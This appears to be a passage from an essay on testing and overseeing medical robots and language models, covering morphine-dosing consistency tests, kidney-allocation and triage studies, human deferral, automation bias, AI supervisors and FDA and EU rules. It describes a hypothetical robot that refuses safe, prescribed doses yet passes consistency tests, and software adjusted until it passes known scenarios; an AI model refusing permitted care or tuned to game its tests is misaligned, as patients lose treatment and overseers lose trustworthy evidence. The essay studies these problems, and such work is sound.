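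The programme's own question, as DARPA's *In the Moment* describes it, is the narrower one of whether aligning a machine with an individual affects that person's willingness to delegate to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a sensible decision to delegate depends not only on shared values but also on how accurate the machine's beliefs are and what actions are available to it. For example, an algorithm with exactly the same priorities as a medic could still misdiagnose a chest wound.

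The method might work better in the morphine case if researchers profiled the patient instead of the clinician. While calm, the patient could answer a few dozen questions about how they weigh pain relief against alertness and risk, and testers could check whether the robot's choices fit the answers. This would come close to measuring whether the robot is right for anyone who thinks the patient's wishes should decide, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the robot should wait for the doctor. McVay and colleagues list decision support for patient advocates among the method's possible future uses.

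### Three consistency tests for the morphine case

Testers can sometimes show that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a robot gives one patient a modest extra dose and refuses it to another whose case differs only in the bed number, it has no good reason for treating them differently. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They run a program on two inputs that differ in a known way and compare the outputs.

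For example, a tester could give the robot a case in which a patient rates their pain at 7 out of 10, breathes 14 times a minute, and will have to wait an hour for the doctor. The tester records what the robot does, then changes one fact at a time.

| Change | What the robot must not do | A fault this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a different name, race or bed number | Change the dose or the waiting time | Bias learned from hospital records |
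| Pain rises from 7 to 9, with the same known cause | Give less morphine or attend to the patient later | Software that discounts patients who complain more |
| Breathing slows from 14 to 9 breaths a minute | Give more morphine | Software that mistakes slow breathing for a sign that morphine is safe |

These tests are useful in a contested case because people on both sides should accept them. Someone who would give the extra dose and someone who would wait for the doctor can agree that worse pain is no reason to give less relief. The pain test would also detect a reversed sign like the one in Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment.

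The tester has to make sure that only one relevant fact has changed. Pain that jumps to 9 for no known reason may be a sign of internal bleeding, so the robot might be right to call a surgeon before giving any medication. The second test therefore specifies the same known cause of pain as the first.

Deciding which details are irrelevant is also a moral judgement. Almost everyone would consider race and bed number irrelevant, but people would disagree about age or a history of drug addiction. A history of addiction may affect the risk of the dose, and it may also prejudice the person giving it.

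### Language models that would not flip a coin

Language models already run some robots, and researchers have tested how these models make medical choices that divide people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

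When one patient had the stronger claim on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and the models did too. The models often departed from the majority in scenarios designed to divide people. For example, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had been waiting.

Several models each seemed to follow one simple rule. In comparisons that varied age, drinking and general health, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People also cared about age, but they sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. A model that always picks the younger patient would do very well on many consistency tests, because almost nothing else about the patients can change its answer.

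Each model's repeated answers also varied much less than the answers of different people. Across 14 scenarios, 17% of human responses went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of responses from eight of the models. This compares many people with one model answering 60 times, and one person answering 60 times might also give consistent answers. But as Dickerson and colleagues point out, a hospital would probably use one model for all its patients, so that model's answer would replace the range of human ones.

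When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly evenly across the scenarios, but the models hardly ever used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still much less than people. The models also rarely declared a tie in other ways, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney. A robot that behaved this way would act as decisively in a contested case as in a settled one, so staff would have no sign that its decision needed review.

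Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. Before training, none of the models flipped a coin instead of making a choice. Afterwards they did, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also failed to flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 45% to 66% accuracy in predicting people's decisions, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data.

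### Responsible but not penalised

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) found almost the opposite behaviour. The study tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In the scenarios, two patients need the same scarce treatment, and one has harmed their own health, for instance by smoking or drinking heavily.

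The models and people gave almost identical answers about whether that patient was responsible for the behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 on a 5-point scale). They differed sharply about what should follow:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |
| Rated it unfair to decide by past behaviour (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |

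Most models chose between the patients at random, but Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the harmful habit. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, although it gave the kidney to the other patient in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people.

Someone can believe that a smoker caused their own illness and also believe that smokers deserve an equal chance of treatment, so a tester shouldn't mark the models down simply for failing to act on their own judgement. Hosseini and colleagues recognise this, and describe the models as consistent but committed to a different moral principle. They also note that there is no consensus in favour of allocating care by past behaviour, so the two-thirds of people who penalised the patient may be wrong.

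It is not entirely clear why these models chose at random so readily when the earlier ones did not. Hosseini and colleagues attribute it to the scenario, where the patients differ only in the harmful habit and its medical effects are equal. A model that disregards the habit has no other basis for choosing between them. Renaming the random option "flip a coin" made no difference. The models were also newer, which may explain part of the change.

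One result from the study shows how a consistency test can mislead. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but it favoured the non-smoker in 85% of hip replacement trials. Smoking makes recovery from hip surgery harder, so there was a reason to consider it that did not apply in the kidney scenario. A tester who had listed smoking as irrelevant would still have recorded a failure.

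### Hidden priorities in emergency triage

Testers can also compare a model's decisions with its own estimates. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, did this for six models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One query asked how likely a patient was to need emergency care. A separate query asked what the patient should do. Together, the answers show how much worse the model treats a missed emergency than an unnecessary trip to hospital, because a decision-maker who wants to minimise the expected cost should send the patient whenever the probability exceeds:

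cost of an unnecessary trip / (cost of an unnecessary trip + cost of a missed emergency)

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as sending a patient to emergency care unnecessarily, the threshold for sending a patient is a 1/11 chance of an emergency, or about 9%. A model that uses this threshold implies a ratio of 10 to 1, even if nobody chose that ratio. This is the same kind of hidden trade-off as a 1% risk limit for morphine, except that here the number doesn't appear anywhere in the code.

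The ratios varied considerably between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that lowered the reasoning setting to save money could change how many missed emergencies its system tolerates.

Yamin and colleagues then stated in the prompt a ratio for how much missed emergencies should count. This is also a consistency test, because giving missed emergencies more weight should never lead a model to send fewer patients to hospital. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely. Claude Fable 5 changed its decisions in the right direction but by less than the prompt called for, and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely adjusted.

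The study also examined why ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, performed poorly. An earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that the service caught only 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The newer models caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Despite the service's poor results, GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered it, was very good at ranking patients by urgency. Telling the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip increased the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing false alarms.

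Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the problem came from the service's priorities rather than its medical knowledge. This seems plausible, but they could not test the service itself, whose instructions are secret. They also found that the service missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would predict at the same false-alarm rate, so its priorities don't explain the whole problem.

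The percentages for clear emergencies depend on an answer key from doctors. To make the key reliable, Ramaswamy and colleagues excluded 384 of 960 cases in which the doctors agreed that the patient needed prompt attention but were unsure whether it had to be in an emergency department. Those are the cases in which a model's priorities matter most. Yamin and colleagues ran a second analysis that counted them all as emergencies. This produces a score, but it assumes that the cautious answer is right where the doctors were unsure.

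### How many scenarios a tester needs

Suppose the robot nurse passes a consistency test in every scenario the tester tries. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent scenarios is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot with a 1% failure rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of getting through 300 scenarios without a violation. A tester who sees no violations in 300 scenarios can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives approximately this upper limit, so the tester needs about 3,000 scenarios without a violation to support a failure rate below 0.1%.

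Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high. If patients on several wards make 200 requests a day, that rate would mean about six failures a month. One failure in 300 scenarios, rather than none, also raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent and resemble the patients the robot will meet. Testers often break the first assumption by writing a few cases and generating many versions of each. If the robot handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so each extra version provides less new information. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

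effective number of scenarios = total / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each case, and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same case, from 0 to 1. Suppose the tester writes 20 cases and makes 15 versions of each. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 scenarios give only as much information as about 38 independent ones, and a perfect score supports a failure rate below about 8%. If every version of a case always gets the same result, the 300 scenarios give only as much information as 20 independent ones, and a perfect score supports a failure rate below about 14%.

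The emergency triage study shows how much this can matter. Its main analysis includes 64 clear emergencies, but Ramaswamy and colleagues made 16 versions of each patient description by changing details such as race and sex, so the 64 probably came from four descriptions. If a model catches all 64 and they are independent, it probably misses fewer than 4.6% of emergencies. If they count as only four independent cases, that upper limit is 53%.

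Making many versions of one scenario is still the right way to check whether race affects a decision, because the tester has to keep everything else the same. But it doesn't show how the robot would treat a new kind of patient. Repeating an identical scenario 300 times helps even less, since it shows only how much the robot's answer varies by chance. The scenarios must also be new to the robot. If the manufacturer has adjusted the software until it passes them, a perfect score is weak evidence of how the robot will treat the next patient.

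### What a consistently wrong machine would score

A robot nurse that never gives morphine would score 100% on all three consistency tests while leaving every patient in pain. Changing the patient's name would not change its decision. It would never give less morphine for worse pain or more for slower breathing, because it always gives none. After 3,000 scenarios, the tester could report with 95% confidence that the robot fails the tests less than 0.1% of the time.

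Comparing this robot with people might not reveal the problem either. A clinician who was far too reluctant to give morphine would find the robot perfectly aligned and might well trust it.

Testers can catch such a robot by adding cases that have an agreed answer. The robot fails if it refuses an ordinary, low-risk dose that the doctor has prescribed. Testers can also check whether a large enough change in a case alters the robot's decision. For example, the robot has to stop giving morphine at some point as the patient's breathing slows from normal to almost nothing.

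The table applies these tests to four robots. The last column is about the patient from the earlier example, for whom another dose carries a 0.8% risk of dangerous breathing depression.

| Robot | Consistency tests | Settled cases | Extra dose at 0.8% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives morphine | Passes all | Fails: refuses safe, prescribed doses | Withholds it |
| Gives the same dose on every request | Passes all | Fails: continues when breathing has almost stopped | Gives it |
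| Stops at a risk of 0.5% | Passes all | Passes | Withholds it |
| Stops at a risk of 2% | Passes all | Passes | Gives it |

The last two robots get identical marks, although one leaves the patient in pain and the other accepts a risk to the patient's breathing.

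## Deciding when a person must take over

If two robots pass every test but still disagree about the extra dose, a hospital could have them hand the choice to a doctor, which researchers call deferral. Deferring can be the wrong decision, because waiting prolongs the patient's pain.

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz shows why an engineer can't treat waiting as neutral. If the engineer forbids a harmful action, the robot does nothing, which may also cause harm, so the engineer forbids inaction too. If the rules also forbid every alternative, they give no answer, and the robot does nothing anyway.

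### When waiting is worth the delay

The numbers in this example are invented. In a certain kind of case, the robot decides wrongly 10% of the time and the doctor 4% of the time, and a wrong decision costs 100 units of harm. The expected cost is 10 units if the robot decides and 4 if the doctor does, so waiting for the doctor gains 6. If the delay costs 2 units, the robot should defer. If the delay costs 8, the robot should act, because waiting would leave the patient 2 units worse off. In general, the robot should defer when:

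(robot's error rate − doctor's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of the delay

A robot's average error rate can hide the benefit of deferring only the difficult cases to a doctor. Suppose the robot errs in 2% of easy cases, which make up four-fifths of the total, and in 42% of difficult ones, for an average of 10%. If an error counts as 100 units of harm and a delay as 8, always acting causes an average of 10 units per case and always deferring causes 12, but deferring only the difficult cases causes 4. This assumes that the doctor's error rate is 4% in both groups and that the robot can tell easy cases from difficult ones. The language models that hardly ever declared a tie between kidney patients would probably be bad at making that distinction.

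The calculation works when people agree on what counts as an error. For example, it explains why the robot medic shouldn't wait for a surgeon's advice if the Marine is bleeding heavily and has agreed to traction.

### Authority instead of accuracy

Measuring the doctor's error rate on the modest extra dose requires first deciding when giving it is right. Someone who puts the patient's wishes first might count 40% of the doctor's decisions as errors, while someone who puts safety first might count 4%.

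A better reason to defer in a contested case is that the patient has authority over their own body and the doctor has legal authority to prescribe. The patient's authority doesn't depend on being right, since a competent patient may refuse a treatment even if the doctor recommending it knows far more. So even a robot that outperformed every doctor in settled cases would have no right to decide how much risk this patient should take for relief.

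Medical knowledge doesn't settle how much the risk to breathing matters compared with a night of pain. One could argue that doctors have authority to prescribe only because they know more than other people, so robots should have it once they know more than doctors. That argument is reasonable for estimating the risk, but not for deciding how much it matters.

### The morphine case when nobody answers

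Scheutz describes a version of the morphine case in a private home. A robot cares for a person who can barely move and wakes in excruciating pain. The robot offers to help them into a more comfortable position, but they ask for pain medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the wireless connection is down. Scheutz stipulates that the medication would be harmless, so the person would suffer only because the robot was following a rule.

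The rule still has a purpose, because a robot that ignores it whenever the robot is sure a drug is harmless will also ignore it when the robot is sure but wrong. That risk is a reason to limit the exception carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving someone in agony indefinitely.

Refusing the dose is easiest to defend for the first few minutes, because the robot can still give it later but can't undo a dose it has given. This argument weakens the longer the patient waits in agony, because nobody can undo that suffering either.

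Meanwhile, the robot should try to reach someone else. A nurse may not have the authority to prescribe, but can examine the patient and might find a new cause of the pain. If three people each miss one call in ten, and their misses are independent, the robot will reach nobody only once in 1,000 attempts. But if every call depends on a wireless link that is down 2% of the time, the robot will reach nobody at least 2% of the time, however many people are on the list. Adding a second route, such as an ordinary telephone line, would then help more than adding a fourth person.

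If nobody answers, the best option seems to be a small dose given under a doctor's standing order. The order could allow it if the pain is severe, the patient is breathing normally and nobody has responded for 20 minutes. The robot would then be carrying out a doctor's decision rather than making its own, although the doctor would have decided without seeing the patient's condition that night.

The order needs to account for why nobody is answering. A broken connection that keeps the robot from reaching the doctor may also keep it from calling for help if the patient stops breathing. The same dose is therefore more dangerous when the link is down than when the doctor is busy and a nurse is nearby. The hospital should also review every use of the order, since a faulty antenna could make an emergency exception routine.

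Scheutz argues that a robot in this situation will not have suitable numbers for the costs and benefits and can't get them in time. He expects a human carer to consider how bad the pain is and whether they could justify breaking the rule afterwards. He is probably right about decisions made at the bedside, but a hospital can do much of this reasoning beforehand. Someone who believes a doctor should assess the patient before every extra dose will still object to the standing order, but they can raise the objection before any patient is in pain.

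### What advance instructions could settle

The patient can also decide some things in advance. *Machine ethics in care* discusses designing care robots as "moral avatars" of the people they look after, so that their moral decisions reflect those people's values. A cancer patient's instructions could cover how much alertness to give up for pain relief, how much risk to accept, and whom to call if the doctor doesn't answer.

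Advance instructions couldn't give a robot legal authority to use a drug that nobody has prescribed, and they might not cover a new illness. They could help when a patient who asked to stay alert later begs for morphine, but only if they specified which wish should count. Even then, some people would give priority to what the patient wants now.

### Meaningful human control

Deferring to someone respects their authority only if they can actually make the decision. The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, isn't really in control.

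Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, apply the idea to surgery. Surgeons need enough time and information to form their own judgement, and they must be able to act on it. What this requires depends on how much the robot does:

- If the robot restrains the surgeon's hand, for example to keep an instrument away from a blood vessel, the surgeon must be able to override the restraint.
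- If the robot performs a task alone, the surgeon must watch and be ready to stop it. This takes more vigilance for soft tissue than for bone, because soft tissue moves less predictably.
- If the robot proposes the plan, the surgeon must understand the reasons for it and have time to compare it with the alternatives.

A surgeon who clicks "approve" on a plan they can't evaluate doesn't have meaningful control, even though the robot waited for permission. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, recommends that every automated function have a declared handover plan, override rights and a named supervisor.

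A simpler rule is to require approval for anything irreversible. İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, asked ten experts about a proposed robot that would navigate the womb by itself but need a physician's approval before cutting tissue or placing an implant. The experts considered physician supervision essential. The rule suits elective operations because the robot can usually stop and wait. It works less well in the morphine case, where the robot would need permission to give a dose but not to leave the patient in pain.

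Ficuciello and colleagues accept that surgeons might have to give up meaningful control in some emergencies. Their example is severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, which a robot might one day stabilise faster than a surgeon could. They suggest a new category of autonomy in which the robot would have full control of a narrow emergency task but not of the whole operation. Under the deferral formula, the harm from waiting for the surgeon would outweigh any benefit from the surgeon's judgement.

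They also identify a conflict between human control and wider access to surgery. Automation could let less experienced surgeons offer microsurgery, such as joining tiny blood vessels. But if only an expert microsurgeon can tell when the robot is going wrong, the hospital still needs the expert.

### Whether supervisors catch errors in time

Many supervisors check a robot's decision instead of making their own, so the calculation depends on how many of the robot's errors they catch. If the robot errs in 10% of cases, a supervisor has to catch 60% of those errors, without overturning any correct decisions, to gain the 6 units in the example. Catching fewer than 20% doesn't make up for a delay that loses 2 units.

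There is little direct evidence about surgeons taking over from autonomous robots. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) adapted a da Vinci surgeon's console for a driving simulator. Fifteen people typed a text message with their heads outside the console while the car drove itself. An alarm then gave them control three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, who was safely on the pavement in half the scenarios.

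Participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to start steering or braking in runs without a collision and 2.8 seconds in runs with one. Takeover time did not predict collisions, but participants' awareness of their surroundings did in the last two of the four scenarios. Collisions also increased in the second scenario, which combined a false alarm with an oncoming car, so a handover can create a danger. The study is small and its participants weren't surgeons, but a surgeon who looks up to find blood filling the camera image would also have to work out what had happened.

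Experienced operators may wait longer than novices before taking over. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), which did not involve surgery, novices stepped in when they saw obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while more experienced operators gave the robot more time to solve the problem. Waiting avoids needless interventions, but it would be dangerous if a surgical robot were cutting the wrong duct.

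Evidence from anaesthesia is somewhat more encouraging about people who only watch. *Clinical triggers and vital signs influencing crisis acknowledgment* reports that, in simulated emergencies, anaesthetists who were observing recognised a crisis at about the same blood pressure as those treating the patient. But many in both groups recognised it only after the patient had deteriorated significantly. The observers were also watching a short simulation, which is easier than supervising a reliable machine for hours.

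Even an attentive supervisor may trust the machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with blood thinners or heart rhythm drugs. Their review was still valuable because it caught the other three-quarters, but a surgeon may have only seconds to notice a robot's mistake, much less time than a clinician has to study a heart tracing.

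Making a robot more accurate can make its supervisors less likely to catch its errors. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, and neither training people about it nor prompting them to check has helped much. If engineers halved a robot's error rate from 10% to 5%, but its supervisor relaxed and caught 30% of errors instead of 60%, errors would still reach the patient in 3.5% of cases, down from 4%.

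Supervisors may also lose the skills they need to take over. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. However, the study compared two three-month periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

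A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, the AI helped doctors look. A surgeon whose robot did the whole operation would get much less practice and would probably lose more skill.

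### The moral crumple zone

A supervisor who can't prevent an error may still get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core. A misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored earlier problems with clogged filters.

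Surgeons may face similar blame. In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues asked 2,191 people who was most responsible for harm in five imaginary operations. In one, a robot performed a hip replacement while a surgeon watched, and the patient ended up in worse pain. Respondents most often chose the surgeon (45.6%), which may be fair, because the surgeon had recommended the operation.

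Better evidence comes from another scenario, in which a robot that had invented a new technique for pancreatic cancer couldn't manage a complication during surgery. The surgeon had only referred the patient, but 33.4% of respondents held the surgeon most responsible, nearly as many as chose the manufacturer (36.7%). But when a robot put a screw in the wrong place despite correct instructions, 63.4% held the manufacturer most responsible.

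A hospital could easily create a moral crumple zone in the morphine case. Suppose one nurse supervises 12 robots at night and has ten seconds to approve each on-screen request for an extra dose. If a patient stops breathing, the log will record that the nurse approved the dose, but not that the nurse had no time to check the patient. Before naming a supervisor, a hospital should ask whether that person could realistically prevent such harm, which is a separate question from who is legally liable.

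### Where there is no specialist

Advocates of autonomous surgery argue that insisting on a specialist can leave patients untreated, such as stroke patients who live too far from one to have a clot removed. The deferral formula supports this argument. Suppose the robot errs in 10% of cases and the specialist in 4%, but brain tissue dies during the transfer to the specialist. If an error counts as 100 units of harm and the transfer as 30, immediate treatment by the robot does 24 fewer units of harm on average. The two options would be equally harmful if the robot erred in 34% of cases.

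A hospital without a specialist also has nobody to take over if the robot punctures a vessel, so an error there may count for more than 100 units. At 500 units per error, the specialist's lower error rate would save 30 units, exactly as many as the transfer adds. A specialist could supervise remotely over a network, but then the robot, much like the robot nurse, needs a plan in case the connection drops halfway through.

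Ficuciello and colleagues also object that fully autonomous robots might be so expensive that they would benefit only wealthy patients and people whom ordinary surgery can't reach, such as astronauts. The price may fall, but advocates who appeal to fairness need to show that poorer hospitals could afford the machines. A health service should also compare the robots with training more specialists, not only with doing nothing.

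Patients may not want the surgeon to leave, even if a robot does the operating. All the participants interviewed for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected their surgeon to be physically present. But they were discussing surgery with a surgeon available, and someone choosing between a robot now and a specialist three hours away might answer differently.

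### AI supervisors

Another proposal is to have software supervise other software. In 2026 ARPA-H funded this approach for its heart-medication agents. According to TechTarget, Stanford University is building the supervisor, which will check the agents' recommendations in three stages. It will filter out unusual recommendations, screen them against rules and pass them to an auditing agent for further investigation. The supervisor is also supposed to explain its decisions. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, plans to run the agents in shadow mode, where they make recommendations without controlling care, and to test them in randomised trials.

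An AI supervisor could examine every decision without getting tired or losing practice, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent errs in 10% of cases. If the supervisor misses 20% of those errors, uncaught errors affect 2% of patients. If both systems learned from similar data and the supervisor misses 70%, the figure is 7%. Fixed rules written by clinicians should help because they don't depend on what either model learned, but they catch only errors that somebody anticipated.

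False alarms could bring back the problems of human supervision. If ten of 1,000 daily medication changes are dangerous, a supervisor that catches eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones will send clinicians about 58 alerts a day, and only about one in seven will be real. Clinicians who learn that most alerts are false may start dismissing them.

Physicians' groups insist that physicians remain central to overseeing medical AI, but evidence on automation bias shows that their presence doesn't guarantee good supervision. TechTarget reports that in a Utah pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of an AI system's recommendations on renewing prescriptions. This is encouraging if they judged each case independently, but some of the agreement may be deference if they saw the recommendation first. A hospital can test a supervisor, whether a person or a program, by planting known errors in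 a simulation and counting how many the supervisor catches.

Even an AI supervisor that caught every planted error would lack the authority to settle a contested case. If it approved the modest extra dose on its own judgement, two machines would have assessed the case without a doctor making the decision. But it could check that the dose met the conditions of a doctor's standing order, and keep calling until a person answered.

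## Approval, records and responsibility after harm

Before a hospital can buy a robot nurse, the manufacturer usually has to satisfy a regulator. If the robot later harms a patient, investigators have to work out what it did and why, and a court may have to decide who pays.

### What US regulators ask

The FDA has not yet published guidance for autonomous surgical robots. In September 2026 it released a 50-page draft on robot-assisted surgery, which covers topics such as system delays, instrument control, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the draft applies only to robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room,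 although some of its advice may be relevant to them. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups asked for changes on cybersecurity, animal testing and simulation.

The FDA scheduled a workshop on the excluded robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. Its *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to share experience that would help the agency evaluate benefits and risks. The planned topics included terminology and future policy, so the FDA is still at an early stage.

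Manufacturers can apply for approval without specific guidance. In the talk *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Agler (2026) warns that adding autonomy may move a device into a stricter category. The maker of a moderate-risk device can often get clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

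Agler lists six risks of autonomy. A machine may harm the patient, fail to adapt to unusual anatomy, or make an error too quickly for anyone to stop it. Clinicians may trust it too much, reject it, or lose track of what is happening. She also suggests that algorithms could triage patients when resources are short. Triage is a moral decision, but her list of risks does not include ranking patients unfairly or overriding their wishes. Her points come from slides for a talk, so the omission may not mean much.

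### The FDA's paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with more detailed ideas about medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce open-ended output such as text. It asked for comments by 19 October. A robot nurse run by a language model would presumably be such a device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper in detail, but Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review and has long argued for some of the FDA's ideas.

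The paper proposes scoring each function of a device on how independently the function acts, from providing information to acting without supervision, and on how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy is low-risk. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician is riskier, and starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one is riskier still. A robot nurse that gave the modest extra dose of morphine on its own judgement would score high on both.

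A robot nurse that withheld the dose is harder to rate for independence. It took no action, so it might score low even though it decided by itself to leave the patient in pain. The FDA's paper describes a similar problem in triage, counting both missed emergencies and sending everyone to an emergency department as harms. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes balancing these errors as one of the trickiest questions in the FDA's paper.

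Some of the proposed tests would catch moral failures by checking whether a device uses coercive language, works equally well for different groups of patients, and waits for a person before acting irreversibly. They would also count false confidence about contested information as a safety failure. If testers applied that standard to moral as well as medical questions, they might fail the language models that hardly ever declared a tie between kidney patients.

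For outputs with no single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. A consensus is a sensible benchmark for settled cases, but the median can be a strange one for contested cases. For example, the certified cancer centres split three ways over one patient, and the median choice by intensity was a single type of chemotherapy, which the fewest centres chose.

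Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, and that formal policy could be years away. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This is a moral trade-off, because patients would get useful devices sooner but the first patients would bear more of the risk.

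### What EU law requires

In the EU, a surgical robot has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation. An independent organisation called a notified body checks compliance for all but the lowest-risk devices. The regulation allows a device to carry some risk if the benefits to patients justify it.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI it classes as high-risk, including AI in medical devices that need a notified body's approval. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) explains that these requirements apply on top of device law. They include managing risks to fundamental rights as well as to health, keeping automatic logs, and designing the system so that people can oversee and stop it.

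Manufacturers of medical robots do not have to meet these requirements yet. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments that postponed several deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law is also expected to take full effect in 2028.

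Some robots may never have to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that the rules do not cover systems already on the market before the deadline unless the manufacturer significantly changes them, and that systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Critics fear that companies will rush to sell risky systems before the rules apply. A robot that went on sale in July 2028 would still have to meet device law, but a private hospital might use it for years without the AI Act's protections.

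The overlap between the AI Act and device law may also shrink. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a mechanism for reducing AI Act requirements where device law already has similar ones. Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework. That would avoid duplicate paperwork, but it would be a loss if the requirement to consider fundamental rights were also dropped.

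### Whether approval covers moral trade-offs

Regulators make moral trade-offs whenever they approve a device that can seriously hurt people. US law requires the FDA to weigh a device's probable health benefits against its probable risks of injury. The FDA made this kind of judgement when it set the 1-in-1,000 rescue limit for Sedasys.

The FDA can also consider what patients value. In 2015 it approved a nerve-stimulating implant for obesity that had missed its main weight-loss target in a trial. The agency said it had taken into account a survey showing that some patients would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss they could expect.

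None of these US and EU rules seems to require a manufacturer to identify its contested choices and explain who would reject them. The AI Act comes closest, because an assessment of fundamental rights should at least consider discrimination. But that assessment would not establish how much risk to a patient's breathing is acceptable for an hour of pain relief.

Two robot nurses that are identical except for their risk limits, 0.5% and 2%, could therefore both win approval. A hospital would then know that neither is unreasonably dangerous, but not which one to buy. Regulators have a good argument for stopping there, because choosing one limit would impose their answer to a contested question on every patient in the country. They could still require manufacturers to publish each robot's limit so that hospitals know what they are buying.

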